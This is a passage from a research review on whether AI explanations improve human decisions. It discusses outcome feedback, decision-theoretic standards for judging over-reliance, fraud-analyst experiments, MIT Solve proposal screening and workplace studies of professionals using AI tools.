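Suppose half of the officers using an AI would open its explanations, and an unopened explanation has no effect. Suppose also that showing the explanations to every officer would raise the rate at which they override the AI by 10 percentage points. If both halves respond alike, the effect is only 5 points when reading is optional. But officers who avoid an explanation may do so because it would change their decision. If explanations would raise overrides by 16 points among officers who avoid them and by 4 points among those who open them, showing them to everyone still has an average effect of 10 points, but making them optional reduces the effect to 2.

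Trust ratings have the same problem. Officers who never open the explanations might keep trusting a biased AI that they would distrust if they looked. Their trust would be unwarranted in Jacovi and colleagues' sense. A study that displays the explanations automatically would miss this, because every participant is shown the evidence of bias. The bank could also display every explanation automatically, but many of Spillner and colleagues' participants barely looked at the explanations on the screen.

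Chan's registered design can separate these effects because some participants always saw an explanation, some never did, and some could choose. Experiments with only the first two conditions cannot estimate how many people would choose to look at an explanation.

Most of this evidence also comes from online experiments, so a defender of laboratory studies can object that relying on it seems inconsistent if results from Mechanical Turk and Prolific do not carry over to a bank. But this report uses the experiments only to test whether such differences matter, as Premise 2 requires. When Buçinca and colleagues changed the task and kept the photographs, the more trusted explanation became the less trusted one. Chan changed the bonus, and people's interest in explanations fell. If results can shift this much between two online conditions, a researcher cannot assume that they will stay the same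 in a hospital or bank.

The experiments cannot predict what will happen in a particular workplace. Chan's participants played loan officers for a small bonus. Real officers answer to managers and applicants, which could make them read far more of the explanations than the participants did. An officer whose only target is the repayment rate might read even less.

Researchers can still study in the laboratory whether people read explanations. They can ask participants to make the decision rather than guess the AI's answer, let them ignore the explanation, and record whether they open it.

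## Outcome feedback and clearly defined decisions

A loan officer who has used the same AI for two years has seen some of its recommendations go wrong and knows roughly what a default costs the bank. Most participants in experiments, however, judge a few dozen cases without outcome feedback, meaning nobody tells them the right answer after each decision, and they may not know which mistakes are worse. Both gaps limit how well they can use an explanation, and the second also limits what researchers can conclude from the results.

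### Comparing studies with and without feedback

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined more than 100 experiments to compare people and AI working together with the better of the two alone. On average, the combination did worse by 0.23 on Hedges' g, a standardised difference like Haag's SMD. It tended to do better than either alone when people were better at the task than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an update on generative AI, they found a similar shortfall of 0.35, although people with AI clearly outperformed people without it.

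In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2026), Berger, Burton and colleagues suspected that people did badly in these experiments partly because they had no chance to learn. They re-examined the 74 studies in the 2024 analysis. The studies typically had one session, with no practice and no outcome feedback, and the median number of cases was 30. Only ten gave feedback, and only three of those looked at how people's use of the AI changed from case to case.

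Berger and colleagues then compared the results of studies with and without feedback. Positive numbers mean that people and AI together beat the better of the two alone:

| | Hedges' g | 95% credible interval | Number of results |
|---|---|---|---|
| All studies, no feedback | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 | 272 |
| All studies, feedback | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 | 98 |
| Explanations, no feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 | 148 |
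| Explanations and feedback | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 | 24 |

When people had explanations but no feedback, people and AI together did clearly worse than the better of the two alone. When people had both explanations and feedback, the estimated difference was positive, but its interval included zero. In studies without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

A hypothetical example shows why explanations and outcome feedback might work together. Suppose an AI judges 95% of loan applications correctly when its score depends mainly on income, and 65% when it depends mainly on the employment record. If the two kinds are equally common, the AI is right 80% of the time. A loan officer working alone is right 75% of the time on both kinds. A feature attribution shows the officer which kind each application is, but not which kind the AI judges less accurately. An officer who has learned this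 from feedback can follow the AI on the income cases and use their own judgement on the others, and will be right 85% of the time. An officer who wrongly guesses that the AI is better on the employment cases, and follows it only on those, will be right 70% of the time, compared with 80% for ignoring the explanations and always following the AI.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out in a footnote to *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that an explanation computed from the application and the AI's prediction would not change the decision of a perfectly rational person who saw both and already knew how they relate to the outcome. Real officers do not start with that knowledge, and seeing outcomes is one way to acquire it.

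The evidence for this account is still limited. The 24 results with both explanations and feedback come from only four studies, and none of the 74 studies varied feedback at random. Studies that gave feedback may have differed in other ways, for example by using tasks at which people and AI were about equally good. Berger and colleagues repeated their analysis controlling for other study features one at a time, and the direction of the results stayed the same. They still call the results correlational and ask for experiments that vary feedback directly.

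### Experiments that varied feedback

One such experiment already existed. In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021; final version 2024), Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues asked 1,511 people on Mechanical Turk and Prolific to predict whether couples who had met at a speed-dating event would want a second date. Participants first estimated the chances alone, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. They practised on two couples, then judged ten that counted towards their pay. The researchers randomly assigned them to receive no explanation, a chart of the factors that mattered to the AI in general, or a chart for the particular couple. They tested each of these three versions both with and without telling participants what each couple had decided.

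Feedback moved people closer to the AI's estimates, raising the weight of advice by about 0.3 standard deviations on both platforms. Explanations had smaller effects, and only one of the four comparisons was statistically significant. Explanations did not make people's predictions more accurate. Feedback improved accuracy by about 0.16 standard deviations on Mechanical Turk, but the improvement on Prolific was smaller and could be due to chance.

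Accuracy may have improved so little because feedback also encouraged extreme reactions. Participants with feedback went beyond the AI's estimate in 21.3% of cases, compared with 8.5% without it, and moved away from the estimate in 6.6% of cases, compared with 3.2%. When following the AI made a prediction worse, they tended to rely on it less for the next couple of predictions, even though it was usually more accurate than they were.

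Ahn and colleagues found no sign that explanations worked better with feedback, which counts against Berger and colleagues' suggestion. But ten cases are too few to establish a pattern in the AI's mistakes. The AI was about 79% accurate, so it would make about two mistakes in ten typical cases. In the loan example, an officer who saw ten outcomes would expect fewer than two mistakes on the employment cases and usually none on the income cases. The experiment is good evidence about brief feedback on a task with unpredictable outcomes, but it doesn't show what an officer could learn from hundreds of loans.

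An older experiment, summarised in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), found that outcome feedback and explanations interact. Participants looked for a camouflaged soldier in 200 photographs and saw a running count of an automated aid's errors. After seeing the aid make mistakes, they distrusted it even when it was reliable, unless they had been told why it might err. This explanation covered the aid's weaknesses in general, whereas most explanations in AI research concern a single output.

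In a newer study, *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned feedback to 420 students. The students answered questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then received advice on five of them from GPT-4.5, an OpenAI language model. For the first four, the researchers made the AI argue either always for the right answer or always for the wrong one. On the fifth, it always argued against a correct answer that the student was very sure of. Some students talked with the AI, while others saw only a one-line statement of its answer.

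| Students who gave up their correct answer | AI right four times | AI wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Answer only, feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Answer only, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

Without feedback, students were about as likely to give up a correct answer to an AI that had been wrong four times as to one that had been right four times, with no significant difference between the two. With feedback, they learned to resist the AI that had been wrong. A conversation differs from an explanation of how a model reached its output, but it does give people reasons, and these were persuasive. Among students without feedback whose AI had always been wrong, 48% gave in when it argued for its answer, compared with 16% when it only stated the answer.

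Students without feedback may have noticed something was wrong but not acted on it. In an earlier experiment in the same series, also without feedback, participants rated an always-wrong AI as making more mistakes than an always-right one, yet they adopted its answer to the final question about as often as the always-right AI's (89% and 90%). *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) found no overall learning when people received an AI's recommendations without feedback.

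Feedback also had a drawback. Two thirds of the students who had seen the AI be right four times out of four then followed it when it was wrong. They had learned how reliable it was overall, which is one kind of calibration, but this did not help them recognise its mistake. Their decision seems reasonable, since they had good evidence that the AI was more likely to be right than they were. Researchers therefore need a way to distinguish a bad decision from a reasonable one that turned out badly.

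### What counts as a bad decision

Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that researchers can call people's decisions flawed only if the participants had enough information to work out the best one. They define a decision problem by four things:

- the possible states of the world, θ, such as whether a patient is ill
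- the signals, v, that the person sees, such as an AI's warning
- the actions, a, that the person can take, such as treating the patient or not
- a scoring rule, S(a, θ), which gives the value of each action in each state.

The person also needs to know how signals and states go together. If π(v, θ) is the probability that signal v and state θ occur together, then after seeing v the person should believe each state to have the probability

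q(θ) = π(v, θ) / Σ π(v, θ′)

where the sum covers every possible state θ′. The best action is the one with the highest expected score:

best action = the a that maximises Σ q(θ) × S(a, θ)

Suppose a disease affects 10% of patients. An AI flags 90% of those who have it (its sensitivity) and clears 80% of those who do not (its specificity). Of 1,000 patients, 100 are ill and the AI flags 90 of them. It also flags 180 of the 900 healthy patients. Of the 270 flagged patients, 90 are ill, so a flagged patient has a one-in-three chance of having the disease.

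Whether a doctor should treat a flagged patient depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Let q be the patient's chance of having the disease. If missing the disease is five times as harmful as treating a healthy person, treatment is better when 5q is greater than 1 − q, or when q is above one in six, so the doctor should treat every flagged patient. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, treatment is better only when q is above one half, and the doctor should treat none of them.

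Now suppose that participants in an experiment treat 60% of flagged patients without explanations and 80% with them, whether or not the patient is ill, and never treat anyone the AI has cleared. This table gives the total cost of mistakes per 1,000 patients, counting each false alarm as 1:

| | Mistakes equally costly | A miss costs five times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Treat nobody | 100 | 500 |
| Treat 60% of flagged patients | 154 | 338 |
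| Treat 80% of flagged patients | 172 | 284 |
| Treat all flagged patients | 190 | 230 |

The explanations made decisions worse if missing a sick patient is as bad as treating a healthy one, and better if it is five times as bad. Under either assumption, participants followed more wrong advice, because two thirds of the flagged patients were healthy. A researcher who counted only how often participants followed wrong advice would report more over-reliance, even if treating every flagged patient was the right policy.

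The word "over-reliance" can therefore mislead. It accurately describes what happened, but if nobody told the participants how harmful each kind of error would be, the researcher cannot say that they relied on the AI more than they should have. One participant may have imagined a deadly disease with a harmless treatment, while another imagined a mild disease with a dangerous treatment.

Participants also need to know how common the disease is. A researcher might tell them only that the AI in this example is right about 81% of all patients. A participant who assumed that half the patients were ill would then put a flagged patient's chance of disease at 82% instead of 33%, and would treat the patient even if treating a healthy person were as harmful as failing to treat an ill one. That decision would be sensible given the participant's assumption, but the assumption is wrong and the experiment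 did nothing to correct it.

Few experiments have met Hullman and colleagues' standard. They examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions published between 2018 and 2021. The standard applied to 39, and all 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only ten gave participants enough information to identify the best decision in at least one condition, and only seven did so in every condition. Four others reported too little detail to tell. In 25 of the 39, the researchers also judged participants by a different rule from the one that determined their pay. For instance, they might pay a flat fee but score participants on accuracy.

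Despite this criticism, findings such as the harm from persuasive explanations of wrong medical advice still hold where researchers assigned explanations at random. But the criticism may undermine the further claim that the participants were biased or trusted the AI too much.

A researcher might rely on what participants already know, for example by not telling them how often flights are late in an experiment on booking flights, since most people have some idea. Hullman and colleagues argue that this would test whether participants' assumptions happen to match the data. They suggest asking people for their own prediction before showing the AI's, so that the analysis can take their prior knowledge into account. They agree that nobody does these calculations in their head, and use the rational decision only as a standard for measuring what people do.

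Researchers can also use such a standard to find out what kind of help people need. Guo, Wu and colleagues split the loss from imperfect decisions into two parts. One comes from following the AI too often or too rarely overall, and the other from following it in the wrong cases. A bank could reduce the first by telling its officers how accurate the AI is. Reducing the second requires information that distinguishes one case from another, such as a useful explanation.

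### Learning at work

Laboratory studies may understate the value of explanations if they leave out what people need to use them. A loan officer who has seen hundreds of outcomes and knows the cost of a default might learn which explanations are a warning sign, while a participant who sees the same explanations for twenty minutes might learn nothing. If the experiments behind the small average benefit Haag reports provided as little feedback as those Berger and colleagues examined, the benefit in real workplaces could be larger.

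Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, propose investigating this by comparing the most that anyone could gain from an explanation on a given task with what people actually gain. If an experiment finds no benefit and the possible gain is close to zero, the explanation contains nothing useful for that decision and practice will not help. If the possible gain is large, people are failing to use something valuable, and feedback or training might change that.

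The 2026 update by Vaccaro and colleagues offers a little support for the optimistic view. Using AI improved people's performance over working alone by more in experiments where the AI gave explanations, and crowd workers gained less from AI than other participants. Both findings come from comparisons between studies, so other differences may explain them, and the analysis did not report separate results for feedback.

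However, many workplaces provide poor feedback too. Jones and colleagues point out that outcomes often arrive late, depend on many things besides the advice, or never become known. A borrower may default three years after the officer approved the loan, by which time the bank may have replaced the AI. Emergency clinicians interviewed for *Pneumonia diagnosis performance in the emergency department* said they often heard nothing about a diagnosis unless the patient came back. Some looked up records out of curiosity but had no reliable way to follow their patients.

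Partial feedback can be misleading as well as scarce. Suppose an AI marks 200 of 1,000 loan applicants as likely to default, and 80 of those 200 would. The bank refuses all 200 and approves the other 800, of whom 40 default. The bank's loan officers see that the AI was right about 760 of the 800 approved borrowers, or 95%. Its accuracy across all 1,000 applicants is only 84%, because it was also wrong about 120 of the people the bank refused, but nobody finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Years of such feedback could leave the officers more confident in the AI than they should be. The bank could approve a few of the marked applicants at random to see how many repay, but it would have to accept some extra defaults.

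Theoretical work on learning to use AI advice often avoids this difficulty. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) assumes that people learn the outcome whatever they decide. It leaves to future research how well they could use the AI's confidence if some decisions left the outcome unknown.

Adding immediate feedback to every experiment would therefore replace one unrealistic condition with another. Immediate feedback suits studies of tasks such as short-term weather forecasting, where forecasters learn the outcome the next day. For the bank, a more realistic experiment would reveal outcomes only for the loans that participants approve, and only after a delay, although following loan officers for months would show more directly what they learn. An experiment without feedback may already be a fair model of an emergency department where staff rarely find out what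 happened to their patients.

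## What changes when a study is made more realistic

The most direct test of Premise 2 would be to run an experiment, then repeat it with the same people under more realistic conditions. Two studies of fraud detection come close. The same three professional fraud analysts took part in both, reviewing orders from the same large online retailer with help from the retailer's own AI. Explanations appeared to make their decisions more accurate in the earlier study, but not in the later, more realistic one.

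The AI gives each order a risk score between 0 and 1,000. The retailer's system automatically approves orders that score below 500, about 82% of the total, and declines those above 617, about 3%. Analysts review most of the rest, so they mainly see the orders the AI is least sure about. They can look at the billing and shipping addresses, the items, the location of the buyer's computer and the history of the card.

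### Half the orders fraudulent

In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) gave the analysts 1,300 past orders in three stages. For the first 200, the analysts saw only the order details. For the next 200, they also saw the AI's score. For the last 900, they saw an explanation as well, with 300 orders for each of three methods: SHAP, LIME and TreeInterpreter, which works on decision-tree models. All three produce feature attributions, and the screen listed the six inputs with the largest effects, in red if they raised the risk and in green if they lowered it.

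This was an application-grounded study in Doshi-Velez and Kim's strict sense, with real users, a real task and real data. But Jesus and colleagues selected the orders so that half were fraudulent, when only about 15% of reviewed orders actually were. The analysts could only accept or decline an order, although at work they can also pass a suspicious one to a senior colleague. The main performance measure was accuracy, which treats all mistakes as equally serious.

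The analysts judged 62% of orders correctly when they saw only the details, 51% when they also saw the score, and 57% to 60% when they saw explanations too. Jesus and colleagues credited the explanations with recovering part of the accuracy lost when the analysts saw the score. They reported that this gain was not statistically significant, but the later study describes it as significant.

### Mistakes in dollars

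In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2024) set out to make the experiment more like the analysts' job. Several of them had also worked on the first study. One of their objections was that a retailer cares about money rather than accuracy. Approving a fraudulent $2,000 order costs the retailer more than approving a fraudulent $20 one, and approving fraud usually costs more than blocking an honest customer.

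They therefore measured percent dollar regret, the share of possible revenue that the retailer loses through wrong decisions:

percent dollar regret = Σ [B × (β + δλ) + F × α] × v / Σ [L × (1 + λ) × v]

Both sums cover every order, and v is the order's value in dollars. L is 1 if the order is legitimate, B is 1 if it is legitimate and the analyst blocks it, and F is 1 if it is fraudulent and the analyst approves it. Otherwise they are 0. The other symbols stand for the consequences of a decision:

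- λ = 3 is the value of a customer's future purchases, as a multiple of the present order. Customers came back 2.3 times a year on average, and the researchers wanted to count several years.
- β = 0.5 is the chance that blocking a legitimate order loses the sale. The customer may simply pay with another card. The data did not show how often this happens, so the researchers assumed even odds.
- δ = 0.1 is the chance that the customer never comes back.
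- α = 3 is the cost of approving fraud, again as a multiple of the order. It covers the lost goods, card companies' charges and penalties, and the risk of attracting more fraud.

The paper gives α as −3, but a negative α in this formula would mean that approving fraud reduces regret, so the value only makes sense as a positive cost. If α is 3 and all orders had the same value, the paper's error rates imply a regret of about 9.1% when analysts saw the score, compared with the reported 8.9%.

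Approving a legitimate $100 order is worth $400 to the retailer, $100 now and $300 later. Blocking it costs $80 on average, because there is a 50% chance of losing the $100 and a 10% chance of losing the $300. Approving a fraudulent $100 order costs $300. An analyst who thinks such an order has probability p of being fraudulent should therefore block it if 300p is greater than 80(1 − p), which is when p is above about 21%. An analyst who only wanted to be right as often as possible would block it when p is above 50%.

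Accuracy and regret can rank the same decisions in opposite orders. Suppose an analyst reviews 20 orders of $100, of which three are fraudulent:

| Decisions | Accuracy | Percent dollar regret |
|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 85% | 13.2% |
| Block two of the three frauds and three legitimate orders | 80% | 7.9% |
| Block everything | 15% | 20.0% |

Approving everything gives the highest accuracy, but it loses the retailer much more money than catching two of the frauds while annoying three customers.

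Amarasinghe and colleagues explain in a longer 2022 preprint that they chose the values after the experiment, using sales data and conversations with the analysts. The analysts therefore worked without being given these costs. Hullman and colleagues would regard that as a problem if the researchers had called the analysts' decisions irrational. The analysts also said that managers often change their goals, for example around Black Friday, so no single formula would fit the whole year. But the findings did not depend on the chosen values, since the researchers tried many other combinations, with fraud costing between one and six times the order's value, and never found a significant difference in regret between conditions.

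### The same analysts in more realistic conditions

The new experiment restored the 15% fraud rate and let the analysts escalate orders to a senior colleague. Amarasinghe and colleagues assumed that escalated orders were always decided correctly, but added ten minutes to the decision time for each one. They also increased the number of orders to 500 per condition and added two kinds of placebo explanation, one listing randomly chosen inputs and the other listing irrelevant facts, such as the last two digits of the buyer's IP address.

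| What the analysts saw | Accuracy, 2021 | Accuracy, 2024 | Percent dollar regret, 2024 | Average time, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order details only | 62.0% | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79.2 s |
| Details and score | 51.0% | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51.3 s |
| Score and SHAP | 59.7% | 81.9% | 9.7% | 67.3 s |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 80.9% | 10.0% | 65.6 s |
| Score and LIME | 58.6% | 83.2% | 11.6% | 57.7 s |
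| Score and random inputs | – | 82.7% | 9.0% | 56.3 s |
| Score and irrelevant facts | – | 81.2% | 9.7% | 62.2 s |

The score alone cut the average decision time from 79 to 51 seconds, mostly because the analysts escalated fewer orders. They escalated 5.9% of orders without the score and 2.2% with it. At ten minutes per escalation, that difference accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved.

The score also raised accuracy by 5.6 percentage points, but the small fall in regret was not significant. The analysts caught about half of the frauds with or without the score. Their accuracy rose because they blocked fewer legitimate orders, a mistake that costs relatively little.

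Adding explanations to the score did not significantly improve regret, accuracy or the rate of escalation, but it slowed the analysts down by 16 seconds per order with SHAP and 14 with TreeInterpreter. The six-second slowdown with LIME could be due to chance. The analysts had both their highest accuracy and their highest regret with LIME. The differences in regret were not significant, but a researcher who looked only at accuracy would have picked LIME as the best method.

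Yet the analysts felt surer of their decisions when they saw explanations. They gave the top answer, "I'm sure", for 24% of orders with the score alone. In Amarasinghe and colleagues' preprint, the figure was 27% with SHAP, 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME. The published paper summarises this as a rise of over 10 points, which is true only of LIME. The analysts were also more likely to say they had enough information to decide.

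With the placebo explanations, the analysts' confidence fell back to roughly the level for the score alone. They rated the information worse than when they saw only the order details, even though those details were still on the screen. So they could tell a sensible explanation from a meaningless one, but their decisions were much the same with both. If the retailer had chosen a system by asking its analysts how confident they felt, it would have paid for extra reading time with no measurable improvement.

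The paper gives too little attention to the possibility that the explanations made analysts worse at catching fraud. The analysts caught 49% of frauds with the score alone and between 38% and 41% with the real explanations. The study gives no reason to think that the explanations helped, and with only about 75 frauds in each condition, it can't establish whether the drop was real or due to chance.

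### Why the two studies disagree

Amarasinghe and colleagues call their conclusions drastically different from the earlier ones and attribute the difference to study design, but part of it comes from how the papers describe their results. Neither study found a statistically significant gain in accuracy when explanations were added to the score. In the first study, the gain was between 5.5 and 8.7 points, but with 200 orders in one condition and 300 in the other, chance could easily produce a gap of 5 points and occasionally one of 9.

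The new fraud rate and the new measure cannot by themselves explain the contrast. If only 15% of the orders in 2021 had been fraudulent, and the analysts had caught frauds and blocked legitimate orders at their actual rates, their accuracy would have been about 72% with the score and 78% to 81% with explanations. The explanations would still have appeared to help. Scoring the decisions in money would not have changed this. If all orders had the same value, regret would have been about 13.8% with the score and between 11.5% and 12.4% with explanations. Either the analysts behaved differently in the second study or the first result was partly luck.

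The analysts' expectations may have affected their behaviour. In 2021, they approved about 78% of the orders they saw with a score, when half were fraudulent. In the later study, they approved 81%, when 15% were fraudulent. They seem to have worked as they normally did, which suited the second set of orders but not the first. An artificial mix of cases can therefore make professionals perform poorly even if their habits work well in their jobs.

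This may also help explain the largest reversal in the table, which is in the effect of the score rather than the explanations. Seeing the score lowered accuracy by 11 points in the 2021 study and raised it by almost 6 in the later one. Each paper treats its effect as significant, although the earlier result (p = 0.08) misses the usual threshold of 0.05. A retailer that relied on the first study might have hidden the score from its analysts and lost the time the score saves.

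Several things changed at once, so it is unclear which mattered. The analysts could now escalate the orders that troubled them most, and they had already taken part in one experiment with the same explanations. To separate these effects, researchers would have to change the fraud rate in one experiment and the response options in another, which would take many more hours of the analysts' time.

The second study has other limits:

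- It had only three analysts. They were all the analysts available for this work, and adjusting statistically for differences between them gave the same results, but other analysts might use explanations differently. Even these three did. One read and double-checked them, one used them if they fitted past experience, and one stopped using those that made no sense and worked faster.
- All three went through the conditions in a fixed order. They saw SHAP first among the explanations, which may be why it slowed them most, and the placebos last, when they may have learned to ignore explanations. The share of orders they approved rose from 72% in the first condition to about 86% in the last two, so some of the differences between conditions may reflect practice or fatigue.
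- The orders were old ones, and a wrong decision cost nobody anything. One analyst found the experiment much less stressful than normal work because there were fewer orders to review in the time. Some of the analysts also seem to have checked the explanations more carefully than they would at work, which would exaggerate the delay.
- The analysts received no feedback during the experiment, whereas at work they periodically learn which orders they misjudged.
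- The researchers measured the analysts' confidence in their own decisions, not their trust in the AI. A person can become surer of a decision because an explanation agrees with it, and still be unwilling to depend on the system.

Counting how often the analysts followed the AI would also have been difficult, because a score in the middle of the range is not a recommendation to approve or decline. The study therefore provides more evidence about whether explanations are useful than about whether they change trust or reliance.

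The explanations probably did not help because they contained little that the analysts did not already know. Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that the AI picks up the same warning signs as an experienced analyst. If so, an attribution that highlights a mismatch between two addresses only repeats what the analyst has already noticed. *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023) reports some support for this from a test without people. Researchers trained programs to detect fraud from the information an analyst would see and tested whether the explanations improved their predictions. As with the analysts, they did not. This test resembles the check that Guo, Ustun and Hullman proposed, and its result suggests that more practice or feedback would not have helped the analysts much.

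Chen and Talwalkar, who both worked on the second fraud study, also describe an experiment on matching scientific papers to reviewers. It used a simplified task and stand-ins for the conference organisers who normally do the matching. Participants who saw highlighting from standard explanation methods made significantly worse decisions than those who saw only the AI's score, although most of them thought the highlighting was helpful. Highlighting designed for the task, which marked similar passages in the paper and the reviewer's work without explaining the AI, improved decisions.

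### Real proposals at MIT Solve

The fraud analysts had to read lists of inputs, but *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations in fluent prose. In this experiment with MIT Solve, which runs competitions for projects with a social purpose, 228 people screened 48 real submissions to Solve's 2024 Global Health Equity Challenge. The researchers counted the 72 people with ties to Solve (employees, sponsors or reviewers) as experts. The other 156 were community screeners.

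In the first round of selection, screeners decided whether each submission was good enough to go further. They could check some criteria against facts, but others were matters of opinion. Screeners worked without AI, with a pass-or-fail recommendation from OpenAI's GPT-4, or with the recommendation and a written rationale. The researchers randomly assigned each screener to two of these three conditions.

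Screeners who saw GPT-4's recommendations, with or without a rationale, were 9 percentage points more likely to fail a submission than screeners without AI help. When GPT-4 recommended failing a submission on objective grounds, a rationale made no significant difference to how often screeners followed the recommendation. When the grounds were subjective, they followed it 12 percentage points more often if it came with a rationale. The pattern was the same for experts and non-experts.

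To test whether the extra compliance improved decisions, Lane and colleagues compared the screeners' decisions with the judgement of an independent expert panel. In a later version of the paper, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), which covers 3,002 decisions, screeners made better decisions with AI than without it, but those who saw rationales did no better than those who saw only recommendations.

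The newest version, as quoted in Wright's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (2026), is less favourable to rationales. It finds that recommendations alone improve decisions but that rationales "do not, despite inducing higher compliance". The versions differ on whether people with rationales did better than people without any AI, but in each, the rationales added nothing to the recommendations.

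The rationales may have increased overall compliance only slightly. According to *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a summary of the research by the consultancy Okoone, screeners agreed with the AI's answer 54% of the time when they could not see it and about 75% of the time when they could, with or without a rationale. The rationales had most of their effect when the AI recommended rejection. Wright reports that screeners with rationales rejected substantially more submissions that the panel would have advanced.

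Screeners followed the AI more often but were no more accurate. Because each decision was either pass or fail, a rationale that persuades someone to switch to the AI's answer makes the decision correct if the AI is right and incorrect if it is wrong. If the total number of correct decisions stays the same, the AI must have been right in about half of the cases where the rationale changed the decision, which is no better than chance.

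Data on mouse movements suggest that some screeners did look more closely. Lane and colleagues found that when the AI recommended failing a submission on objective grounds, screeners who clicked more were more likely to overrule it, especially if they were shown a rationale. Screeners who already doubted the AI might have clicked more to find support for that doubt, so the clicking may not have caused the overruling. But the finding fits the idea that a rationale is most useful when it makes a claim the reader can check.

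The panel's judgement is also a weaker standard than the retailer's records of fraud. Four experts can be wrong about which health project will succeed, and a rejected project may never be tried, which would leave their mistake undetected. "Better decisions" here means decisions closer to the panel's, so if the panel was too generous, some of the extra rejections may have been sensible.

### When results carry over

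The MIT Solve results look much like those of controlled experiments. Khanna and colleagues likewise found that written explanations made medical students more likely to agree with the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. The students answering exam questions and the screeners reviewing real proposals both had to judge a fluent argument without an easy way to check its conclusion.

Experts at MIT Solve were as easily influenced as everyone else, whereas clinicians in Xu and colleagues' dermatology experiments were much harder to persuade than lay people, according to DHInsights. This may be because a dermatologist can check a claim such as "irregular border" against the picture of the mole, while there is no similar way to check whether a project is innovative enough. The difference may also come from how experts were defined, since people with a tie to MIT Solve do not necessarily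 know much about health care.

The second fraud study also agrees with the controlled experiments. Haag's meta-analysis found that explanations added very little to the benefit of an AI's advice, and the analysts in the second study gained nothing measurable from them. The 2021 study, which used professional analysts and real orders, is the exception. Haag's average would have been a better predictor of the second fraud study's result than the first fraud study was.

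This weakens the case for Premise 2 as a general rule, since making a study more realistic does not always change what explanations do. The two fraud studies show only that an uncertain gain failed to reappear, not a clear reversal, but they do support a narrower version of the premise. The effect of the score on accuracy changed direction between the two studies, and the value of any change in the analysts' decisions depended on the fraud rate and the costs of each mistake. An experiment in which researchers set the mix of cases and count every error equally cannot show any of these.

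A result is more likely to carry over to a real setting if it depends on something the study and that setting share, such as readers who cannot check a persuasive claim. Before applying the MIT Solve finding to its loan officers, a bank could ask whether they have the means and time to check what a rationale says about an applicant. The finding may not apply to a claim about income that they can compare with a payslip, but it probably applies to a claim that the applicant's business plan is unconvincing.

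Nobody ran a laboratory version of the MIT Solve experiment with the same proposals and rationales. Its results agree with those of Khanna and colleagues, but they come from different people doing different tasks, so some of the agreement could be coincidence. Neither case measured trust as an attitude, so a laboratory finding about trust ratings could still fail in a workplace even where the findings about decisions hold.

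## How workplaces shape trust in AI advice

Even the more realistic of the two fraud studies was an experiment. At work, people who use AI advice also have colleagues, managers, deadlines and rules to think about, and they may have used the same tool for years. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), a study of one child welfare agency, argues that such conditions largely determine how people carry out a decision, and that researchers have to spend time in the workplace to understand them. If so, an experiment with one person at a screen leaves out much of what makes people trust or distrust an AI.

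### Four studies of professionals

Three research teams studied professionals using AI tools on real cases. In Thailand, nurses photograph the eyes of people with diabetes to check for diabetic retinopathy, which can cause blindness, then wait for a distant specialist to read the pictures. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics that were trying out a Google system that read the pictures on the spot.

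*To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) studied three departments of a large US hospital where radiologists used AI tools to help diagnose breast cancer, diagnose lung cancer or estimate the age of a patient's bones.

For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues spent about 37 hours with nine call screeners and four supervisors in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. These workers decide whether the county should investigate reports that a child may be at risk. Since 2016, a tool has given them a risk score from 1 to 20 for each report.

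The fourth study was closer to a laboratory experiment. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) asked 24 intensive-care clinicians over Zoom to choose treatments for four past patients with sepsis. The AI was a working research model, but the clinicians did not use it in their jobs and their choices affected nobody.

The radiologists' and call screeners' tools gave no reasons for their outputs, so those two studies show how people manage without explanations and what they might want from an explanation.

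### Information the AI lacks

An explanation can only describe the information the AI used. In many experiments, participants have no other information to check the advice against. Professionals often know more about the case, so they may trust the same AI in one case and not in the next.

In one case the Allegheny workers described, a child's report received a high score, apparently because the records included the child's father. The call screener knew that he was in jail and had no contact with the child, so the workers overrode the score. Another report received a low score, but the caller had described worrying behaviour by a visiting relative whom the tool did not take into account. Workers also distrusted high scores for families in which parents in a dispute kept reporting each other, because every new report can raise the score. Kawakami and colleagues think such knowledge explains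 an earlier statistical finding that the workers were able to spot and override mistaken scores.

A feature attribution that listed the father's record would have shown the call screener at once why the score was too high. Without one, workers tried to figure out how the tool worked. They bet on the next score, and sometimes they left out a family member, ran the tool again and compared the two scores. Their guesses were often good, but they also drew false conclusions. For example, they believed that adding people to a report raised the score, when a larger number of children lowers it.

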